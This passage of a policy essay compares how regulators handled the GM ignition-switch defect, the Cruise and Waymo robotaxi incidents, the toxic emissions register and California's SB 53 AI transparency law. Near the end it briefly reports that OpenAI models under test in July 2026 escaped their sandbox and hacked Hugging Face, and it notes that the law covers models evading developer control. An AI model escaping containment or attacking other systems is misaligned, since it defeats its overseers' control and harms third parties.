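The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other GM models turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and the power steering. This could also disable the airbags, so they might not deploy if the driver lost control and crashed.

GM engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch did not meet the company's own specification, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. When drivers reported stalling in 2004 and 2005, GM decided the stalling was not a safety problem. It rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and instead sent dealers advice to pass on to customers.

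NHTSA also heard about the problem early. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes the reports the agency received. In September 2003 an Ion driver complained that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. In March 2005 GM submitted a field report from an employee who had stalled a Cobalt on a highway in the same way. That June a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she blamed the switch and called for a recall.

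These people had identified the faulty switch but had not connected it to airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in February 2007, in a report on a fatal Cobalt crash. He noted that the switch seemed to have been in the accessory position when the car hit some trees, and that this had stopped the airbags from inflating. He also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt switches turning off while people were driving.

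In April 2007 NHTSA's crash investigators concluded that the switch might explain why the airbags had failed in that crash. The investigators said they sent their report to the defects office, but the office told the auditors that its staff did not review it. GM supplied the trooper's report in June. Two employees of the defects office read it, but neither recorded what the trooper had written about the switch.

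That September, a screener proposed investigating airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording its reasons. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed the failures on drivers not wearing seatbelts and on cars leaving the road. An airbag specialist had also found that the two models had about the same rate of airbag complaints as similar cars.

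That comparison could easily have missed the defect. Suppose two hypothetical models each attract ten airbag complaints per 100,000 cars. The first model's complaints have many different causes, while in eight of every ten complaints about the second, the key had moved to "accessory". The complaint rates are identical, but anyone who read the second set would find a pattern.

NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted the office to learn more quickly because people had died. The office assigned the screener to watch for new cases, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over. In February 2010 two employees read a report on another fatal Cobalt crash in which the switch was in the accessory position, and neither passed it on. Another screener reconsidered the 2007 proposal in 2010 but dropped it because the complaint rate was falling. A 2011 analysis of 22 models with possible airbag problems ranked the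 Cobalt second for injuries and fourth for fatal incidents, but the office still did not open an investigation.

### How the defects office used its data

The auditors found weaknesses at almost every stage. Manufacturers had to assign each problem to one of 24 categories, although a car can have more than 15,000 parts. GM filed one report about the switch under "engine", another under "electrical", and a bulletin to dealers about the same problem under "steering". Some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". NHTSA could inspect companies' records to check what they sent, but it never had. The head of the defects office told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system".

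The staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics. They had not worked out what results to expect from cars without defects, so they could not tell a real trend from chance. In 2012 GM started sending field reports in a newer Microsoft Word format that the office's software could not read. Staff then reviewed only one of thirteen reports that may have involved the switch, and did not notice the software problem until after the recall.

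One employee did the first screening of every consumer complaint, about 330 a day in 2014. Other duties took up half his time, so with four hours a day for screening, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He set aside about 90% of them. Between early 2013 and the recall, he set aside about 97% of the complaints about the GM cars, forwarding only 27 of 926.

More staff would have helped, but the office's own practices also limited its investigations. NHTSA's lawyers said that to force a recall, the agency had to show that a defect was serious and either how often it occurred or what caused it. The manager in charge of screening wanted all three before he would even propose an investigation. Three of his screeners did not know that their division could demand information from a manufacturer without opening an investigation. Officials also preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall,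 and about 70% of investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. An office that investigates only when it is fairly sure of the answer will miss defects that nobody yet understands.

The pattern is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models over eleven years, and many were too vague to help or had nothing to do with the switch. GM had more data and far more engineers, yet by the Justice Department's account GM did not establish until 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. Still, NHTSA had two reports in 2007 that suggested this explanation, one of them by its own investigators. The agency had the information and the power to act, but failed to do so because nobody put the evidence together.

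NHTSA accepted all seventeen of the audit's recommendations. However, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency's defects office had written a training plan in response to a 2011 audit but had not put it into practice.

### What GM's silence added

By the spring of 2012, some GM supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could disable airbags and that people had died in crashes where this may have happened. The company had five days to report a safety defect but took about 20 months. Staff kept the matter outside the normal recall process while they prepared to explain it, and GM dealers kept selling used cars with the switch for about a year. GM recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014 and extended the recall to more than two million by March. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges.

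GM first acknowledged 13 deaths. CNNMoney (2015) reports that the compensation fund GM set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million. The fund rejected 349 other death claims. In 74% of the deaths it accepted, it judged that people in the car were partly responsible, for example because they were speeding or not wearing a seatbelt. The total counts claims that met one administrator's criteria, so other methods could give a higher or lower number.

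The recall would have come nearly two years sooner if GM had obeyed the five-day rule, and more than four years sooner if NHTSA had opened an investigation in November 2007 and taken two years to force a recall. An investigation might have failed to find the cause, but on these assumptions the agency's poor analysis delayed the recall more than the company's concealment did. In the PFOA case, concealment probably caused the longer delay.

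### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company that GM controlled. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed officials ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, with no end date (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)).

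Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. A law firm it hired to investigate found in January 2024 that employees had intended to play the whole video for regulators and rely on it to show what happened. Bad internet connections interrupted some of the showings, and the employees did not point out the dragging. These findings make it less clear that Cruise meant to deceive regulators, but a company that knows its car has dragged someone should tell them.

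The DMV gave four legal grounds for the suspension, according to Self Drive News. Two of them, also reported by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The case therefore does not show how quickly the DMV would have acted on the collision alone. Nor had the permit system made the DMV especially cautious beforehand. In August it had responded to earlier crashes by asking Cruise to halve its fleet, and the remaining cars kept driving.

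The fines came later and were small, about $2.1 million in total. California's utilities regulator, which also oversees driverless passenger services, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. Cruise then agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. Losing the permits mattered much more. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver in California again, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

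### Federal crash reports and Tesla

Companies filed the reports that led to the federal penalties under an order NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but require a person to pay attention. Companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and send an update after ten days. This was much faster than the TREAD Act's quarterly reports.

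NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only notable consequence was a towed car, and they have to report a minor driverless crash only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage.

There was a case for trimming the reports. Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to discard about 25% of the crashes in the federal data because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)). But a larger gap remains because the order makes companies report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the mandatory reports cannot be used to calculate crash rates (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). FDA's reports likewise cannot be used to calculate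 how often a drug harms its users. Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

The order was a secondary factor in the largest recall of driver-assistance software. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It already knew about those crashes, but reports filed under the order helped it find others. It also demanded data from Tesla, compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems, and reviewed 956 crashes in all. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to give drivers more warnings to pay attention, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis.

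The investigation had taken two years and four months, and Tesla sold cars with Autopilot throughout. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update worked, because some updated cars had crashed. The agency had also found that Tesla mostly received data only on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Nationally, airbags inflate in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes. Because companies can't report crashes they don't know about, a short reporting deadline does not guarantee complete data. The order can also make a company with well-connected cars look worse than one whose cars transmit nothing.

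### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. California imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could let them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving (Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026)). It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

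On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the practice an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

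The DMV was able to add a freeway restriction without taking away the whole permit. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week. The restriction applies only in California, but Waymo again paused freeway rides everywhere.

The DMV took six days from November 5, but almost six months from the first known incidents in May, to impose a restriction that will last until the problem is fixed. During those months, it let Waymo return to the freeways with changes that did not work. A permit lets a regulator act quickly, but the regulator can still accept an inadequate fix.

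### Who has to prove what

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA receives a complaint that describes the GM switch problem (September 2003) | GM begins the recall (February 2014) | 10 years 5 months |
| NHTSA's crash investigators link the switch to airbag failure (April 2007) | GM begins the recall (February 2014) | 6 years 10 months |
| GM knows that the switch can disable airbags (spring 2012) | GM tells NHTSA (February 2014) | Reporting delay of about 20 months |
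| NHTSA begins investigating Autopilot (August 2021) | Tesla recalls the cars (December 2023) | 2 years 4 months |
| Cruise's car drags a pedestrian (October 2, 2023) | The DMV receives the full video (October 13) | Reporting delay of 11 days |
| The DMV receives the full video (October 13, 2023) | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits (October 24) | Action delay of 11 days |
| Waymos enter a construction closure (November 5, 2026) | The DMV bars Waymo from freeways (November 11) | 6 days |

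The Cruise delays are approximate, because the DMV heard about the dragging from the other agency before it had the video.

The two systems differ most in what happens while the facts are unclear. NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can order a recall. Until then the manufacturer can keep selling the car, so it loses little by disputing the defect. Under California's rules, the DMV must immediately suspend a testing permit if public safety requires it, and the company has to satisfy the DMV before it can resume. Waymo's restriction will last until the company demonstrates "effective corrective action", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

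Suppose a car company and a regulator disagree about whether a steering fault is dangerous, and settling the question will take a year of tests. Under recall law, the car stays on the road in the meantime, so the company has little reason to hurry. If the car instead needs a permit and the regulator has suspended it, the company will want to finish the tests quickly because the car can't be driven until they are done. Suspension also puts the burden of proof on the company, which can meet it more easily because it has the engineers and the data. Drug approval works in much the same way before a medicine goes on sale.

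A permit also makes concealment less useful. The DMV did not have to prove exactly what Cruise had hidden or why before taking its cars off the road. Cruise had to regain the agency's trust to get its business back, whereas GM's silence in 2012 put no licence at risk.

The burden of proof explains only part of the difference in speed. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and can ground it overnight, while GM's cars belonged to more than two million people who needed them to get to work. A taxi that drives into a construction zone is also much easier to notice than a weak switch that looks like driver error in a crash report. And the DMV had only a few companies to watch, so it might miss problems too if it had to screen 330 complaints a day about hundreds of models.

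### When a fast restriction is a mistake

A regulator that can act within days can act on weak evidence, even against a company with good safety figures, such as Waymo. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death. The independent IIHS study found a smaller reduction of 68%, from 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers to 1.28 for Waymo's cars (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix (ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026)).

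If those rates applied on freeways, the restriction that the DMV imposed in response to incidents that hurt nobody would cause almost three extra crashes for every million miles it shifted from Waymo to human drivers (4.06 − 1.28 = 2.78).

But that calculation probably overstates the harm. Some passengers will still take a Waymo on a slower route. The rates also may not apply to freeways. Most of Waymo's miles probably come from ordinary streets, because it had offered passengers freeway trips for only about six months when it paused them in May. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

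An average crash rate can also hide a rare but severe danger. If Waymo's cars killed a road worker once every 20 million freeway miles on average, the company would still have a 78% chance of driving 5 million freeway miles without such a death (e^−0.25 ≈ 0.78). The cars had already driven into several construction zones, including after Waymo had tried to fix the fault, so waiting for a death would be a poor way to discover the problem.

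The freeway restriction therefore seems reasonable. It covers only the roads where the problem occurred, and the DMV can lift it once Waymo shows that the cars recognise construction zones. A mistake would have done more harm in Cruise's case, because the suspension covered all its driverless cars and helped to end the business. Cruise might have become as safe as Waymo, and San Francisco would then have had a second company competing to replace human drivers.

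## Toxic emissions: a public register with no power behind it

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals in a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The law behind it sets no limit on those releases and gives nobody a power comparable to NHTSA's to order a recall or California's to suspend a permit. Reported emissions still fell by almost half within a few years, which makes the register the best argument for disclosure alone.

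In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in one night. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak the next year. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the register. Most federal environmental programmes set standards and specify how factories must operate, but the register relies on publicity, as EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* explains.

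A factory files a form for each listed chemical that it makes or uses above a set amount. The factory reports how much it released to air, water and land during the year, and how much it recycled, treated or sent elsewhere. The form is due to EPA and state officials the following July, and EPA puts the figures online. At first only manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees had to report, on about 300 chemicals. The list now has 799 chemicals and 33 categories, and metal mines, power plants and some other industries report too. EPA received reports from 21,669 facilities for 2023.

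### The reported decline

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). They more than halved in 22 states and rose in only three. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) credited the register with a significant voluntary decrease beyond what the law required.

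The decline later slowed. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that releases fell 54% from 1998 to 2023. Borst (2025) reported for E&E News that they rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

Nobody had tracked toxic emissions nationally before the register, so researchers cannot check whether emissions were already falling. They have had to look for indirect evidence that the reductions were real and that publicity caused them.

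### How much of the decline was real

The list of chemicals has changed repeatedly, with more than 200 additions in 1995 alone. Removing chemicals can create a false decline in the total, whereas adding them raises it. Bui checked for this at oil refineries. Only three of the changes affected chemicals that refineries reported, and her results held without them. Refineries had not cut production or switched to unlisted ingredients either, so she concluded that they had really become cleaner. But much of their reduction was in waste put on or under land. Their toxic air emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, while their much smaller releases to water rose by 54%.

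*Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 1999) cites a finding by Natan and Miller that more than half of the reported reductions in production waste were "paper reductions". For example, a company could move a waste stream into a category that it did not have to report. Factories may also estimate their emissions instead of measuring them, so a new formula can lower the reported figure without any change at the plant. The EPA inspected only about 3% of the reports each year.

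*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. Where companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular factory misreported.

Researchers can also check the first digits of the reported figures. In many large data sets, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is known as Benford's law, and invented figures often depart from it. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used this test in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and concluded that companies' reports on lead had become more accurate. Some of the early decline was therefore probably an artefact of reporting, but nobody has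 established how much.

### Did investors punish polluters?

EPA published the first national figures on June 19, 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) tested whether the figures were news to journalists and investors. He used an event study, which predicts a company's share return on a given day from the market's return, then treats the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect of the news. If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally matches it rises by only 0.3%, the "abnormal return" is −0.7%.

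Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions, and that the average company in the register lost $4.1 million in market value that day. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most cut their emissions more than others in the same industry over the next three years. Together, the two studies suggest how disclosure could work without a regulator: publicity costs shareholders money, and managers respond by polluting less.

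Bui found a flaw in the first step. The usual calculation treats each company's loss as independent evidence, but EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved all the shares together. In 1990, for example, the figures came out on the day OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, announced a price increase, and oil shares rose.

Bui repeated the analysis for oil companies. On the first release date, those in the register had an abnormal return of about −0.7%, in line with the earlier studies. But when she allowed for the shared date, the evidence largely disappeared. Returns were statistically unusual on only four of the fifty days she examined, two positive and two negative, and chance alone would produce two or three such days. Companies in the register also did no worse than oil companies outside it.

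Her result may not apply to every industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, a 2013 event study of three polluting industries, found that investors reacted differently to each. A $4.1 million loss is also small for a large company, and the evidence that investors drove the reductions is weaker than the early studies suggested.

### What regulation was doing at the same time

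Bui then compared refineries in different states. Some states added nothing to the federal register, some added more reporting, technical help or grants, and others set numerical targets for cutting toxic releases, ranging from 10% to 70%. Refineries in states that added only reporting, help or grants were no cleaner than those in states that added nothing. In states with targets, refineries released at least 10 pounds a year less for each barrel of daily capacity, after she adjusted for how dirty they had been at the start.

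That estimate is larger than the average release in her whole sample, about 9 pounds, so its exact size is doubtful. Refineries in the target states also started out much dirtier and had more room to improve. Still, they became cleaner after their states adopted the targets, while extra reporting without a target made no measurable difference.

Refineries also released less toxic pollution where the government more strictly regulated ordinary air pollution, such as soot and smog. Equipment that captures one kind of pollutant often captures others. Bui concluded that older rules had achieved some of what people credited to the register.

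Canada set up a similar register in 1993, and reported on-site releases from factories fell by 30% in five years. Among factories that reported throughout, Harrison and Antweiler traced about half of the reduction to Kronos, a paint pigment plant in Quebec that had changed its process after federal and provincial enforcement actions. Pulp and paper mills, which faced new national rules, accounted for much of the rest. Without Kronos and the mills, releases rose by 7%.

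Measuring emissions by weight can also hide an increase in danger. If a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of one solvent with 700 pounds of another that is twice as toxic, its reported releases fall by 30%, but its releases weighted by toxicity rise by 40%. Something like this seems to have happened in Canada, where Harrison and Antweiler found that the 30% fall in the weight of reported releases became a 9% rise after they adjusted for toxicity. Their adjustment does not account for how many people were exposed, so it is only a rough guide to the harm.

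### How publicity can work without a regulator

The law was meant to inform a factory's neighbours, but the evidence that they respond is mixed. Bui and a colleague found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, but Sanders, another economist, found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when the register gave them more data. Even a fall in house prices would not necessarily hurt the factory, which might want to buy the land.

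Newspapers can draw attention to the figures. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and tended to emit less. The coverage may not explain the whole difference, because newspapers are more common in cities, where officials may watch factories more closely. Political organisation seems to matter too. Harrison and Antweiler cite a study by Hamilton in which emissions fell more where more residents voted, while property values, education and the share of black residents made no significant difference. But other studies found that richer or whiter communities fared better.

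Some managers responded before the public saw the data. In June 1988, as the first reports were due, the chemical company Monsanto, which had just had to add up its toxic air emissions, promised to cut them by 90% by the end of 1992. Compiling the data can also reveal waste that costs a company money. Harrison and Antweiler cite a study of a disclosure programme in Indonesia, where one of the main benefits was prompting companies to look for savings.

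Companies may also have cut emissions because they expected regulation. Khanna and Damon, whose work Harrison and Antweiler review, studied an EPA programme in which companies volunteered to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995. Expected clean air rules and possible liability for contaminated land were among the strongest influences on those companies' releases. Investors may have had similar worries. In Canada, share prices fell when companies announced spending on pollution equipment, so shareholders there apparently did not value lower pollution for its own sake. If fear of the law drove the reductions, publicity depended on a regulator for its effect and would do less in a country without one.

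### When disclosure changes behaviour

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call laws of this kind "targeted transparency", meaning that the government requires companies to publish specific facts in order to change specific behaviour. In their account, such a law works only if people receive the facts at a time and in a form that fits a decision they are already making. People must also understand the facts, care about them and have an alternative. Their choices must then harm the company, and its managers must notice and respond by reducing the danger.

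Their clearest example is the hygiene grade in the window of a Los Angeles restaurant. A customer can understand a "C" and eat elsewhere, and the owner notices the empty tables. A list of chemical releases meets these conditions much less well. Few people know what 40,000 pounds of xylene a year means for their health, and moving house is expensive. Drivers also cannot easily tell which refinery made their petrol.

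*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) provides some of the best causal evidence that simpler disclosure works. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking water standards, and larger suppliers had to mail it to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%. But regulators could already enforce the legal limits covered by the reports, so the study is good evidence that publicity can strengthen a restriction and weaker evidence that it can replace one.

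### From the register to new laws

The register may have done more by helping legislators than by changing markets. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to list 189 hazardous air pollutants and require EPA to limit industry's emissions of them. EPA had set limits for only seven such pollutants in the previous twenty years. The register's influence on the legislation is well documented. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on clean air, had publicised early totals from companies' reports in March 1989, and supporters cited the billions of pounds of toxic air emissions when they argued for the bill.

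It's much less clear that Congress would have done nothing without the register. Legislators had been trying to revise the Act for most of the 1980s, partly because of acid rain and smog, and Bhopal had already made toxic gas a political issue. President Bush announced his own proposal, which covered toxic emissions, a week before EPA published the first national figures. The register did not start the effort, but it probably strengthened the toxics provisions and made them harder to oppose.

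Even with the new statute, EPA did not issue its main rule for organic chemical plants until 1994, almost six years after the first reports were due. That was still faster than the national response to PFOA, and the reports had at least given Congress a starting list of chemicals and sources.

States used the register as well. About 35 had expanded their own right-to-know laws by 2004. Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in July 1989, which set a statewide goal of halving toxic waste and required large users of chemicals to plan reductions. The national figures had come out only a month earlier, too late to have prompted the act, but it drew on the federal list and reporting system. Bui thought state action of this kind was the most likely way for the register to have reduced emissions at refineries. If she is right, disclosure did enable later intervention, through legislatures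 willing to set targets once they had numbers.

EPA also uses the register to look for factories that may be breaking other laws. One study found that factories reporting larger releases received more inspections, but it could not rule out that officials were already watching those factories before the register existed.

### The register in 2026

EPA is still expanding the register, adding another PFAS chemical in February 2026, with the first reports due in July 2027. But a later government can weaken disclosure rules as easily as emission limits. In December 2006, the Bush administration let some polluters report less detail, according to U.S. PIRG (2007), a campaign group. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

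In 2026 people lost some of the help they needed to interpret emissions data. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports that EPA still publishes raw pollution figures but left cancer risk estimates out of its latest national update, after more than two decades of providing them. In 2023 the Union of Concerned Scientists had used those estimates to map 23 sterilisation plants whose emissions of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, raised the cancer risk nearby, and campaigners then used the map to press for tighter limits.

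The register lists the pounds of a chemical released each year, not its concentration in the air outside people's homes. Residents can pay for their own measurements, but these are slow and cover only a small area. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) and two research groups sampled the air at three places in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. Average ethylene oxide levels were 50 to 172 parts per trillion, or 4 to 16 times the level at which lifetime cancer risk reaches the upper limit of what EPA's guidelines treat as acceptable.

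The threat of regulation has also weakened. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency's retreat from protecting air and water. If companies cut their emissions partly because they expected the EPA to act, they should now feel less pressure from the same published figures.

### Would publicity work for AI training?

Reports on AI training meet few of the conditions that Fung, Graham and Weil describe. Factories at least report their emissions in pounds, which anyone can compare with last year's. Training compute has a unit too, but it measures the size of a training run, not its danger. Safety test results are closer to what people need to know, but developers can choose different tests, and few readers could judge what a score means. California keeps reports of critical safety incidents confidential, so the public never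 sees some of the most important reports.

Toxic emissions also happen every year, so a company that reduces them can show it. Serious AI accidents are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is safe, just as Waymo's record could not rule out a rare but deadly fault. Reports of near misses would be more informative, but a developer that looks harder for them will find more and may appear worse than a careless competitor.

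Publicity could still affect AI developers more than it affects refineries in some ways. There are only a few large developers, and journalists follow them closely. Many business customers can switch models more easily than a family can move away from a factory, and skilled employees can leave. Having to compile a record of failed safeguards might also alarm a developer's managers, as the first emissions totals apparently did at Monsanto. But customers mostly choose the model that serves them best, and a catastrophe could hurt millions of people who had never bought anything from the model's developer. Those people would have no influence as customers and, like the neighbours of a chemical plant, would depend on a government that could act for them.

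## California's AI law and the 2026 OpenAI incidents

California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 11 days after seeing the full video of one dragging a pedestrian. The state has no comparable power over companies that build AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and report certain accidents, but it doesn't let anyone stop them from training or releasing a model.

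The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. The attorney general investigated and sued anyway, using older laws that apply to any business. OpenAI paused some of its own work, but as of early December, no regulator or court appears to have ordered it to restrict anything.

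### Who has to report, and what

A company's duties depend on its size. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later adjustments to the model count toward the total, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

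Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

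A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also follow the framework, but the Act sets no standard for the contents, so a developer can comply while promising little. It can also change its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

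A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers have to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only in-house. Instead, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

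Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

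The Act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish these employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong, because an older labour law still protects other employees who report a violation. But the new rules do not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports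 something dangerous but legal.

### What the state can do with a report

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers file. Both Cal OES and the attorney general can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Act gives neither any power to halt training, delay a release or withdraw a model. It also gives Cal OES no investigative power, so the office can't demand a developer's records to check whether a report is complete. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim about risk. That description is generous, because the law lets officials inspect only what companies send them.

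Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duties, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer risks this penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Smaller developers face no fine under the Act, even for hiding an incident. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

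The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the legislature may receive them without the parts that companies call trade secrets. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. Until then, people outside government have no reliable way to know how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

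### How the law became narrower

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and maintain a "kill switch", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Eight California members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

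Legislators also weakened the new bill before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They also made companies' assessments of internal use confidential and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. But they lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 deaths, according to a previous analysis by the committee, and the final law set it at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

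Limiting reports to incidents that cause harm can keep an agency from being overwhelmed, as NHTSA's lone screener was by 330 complaints a day. But only a few companies train frontier models, so Cal OES was unlikely to have that problem. The limit also meant that the state would learn of most near misses only if developers reported them voluntarily.

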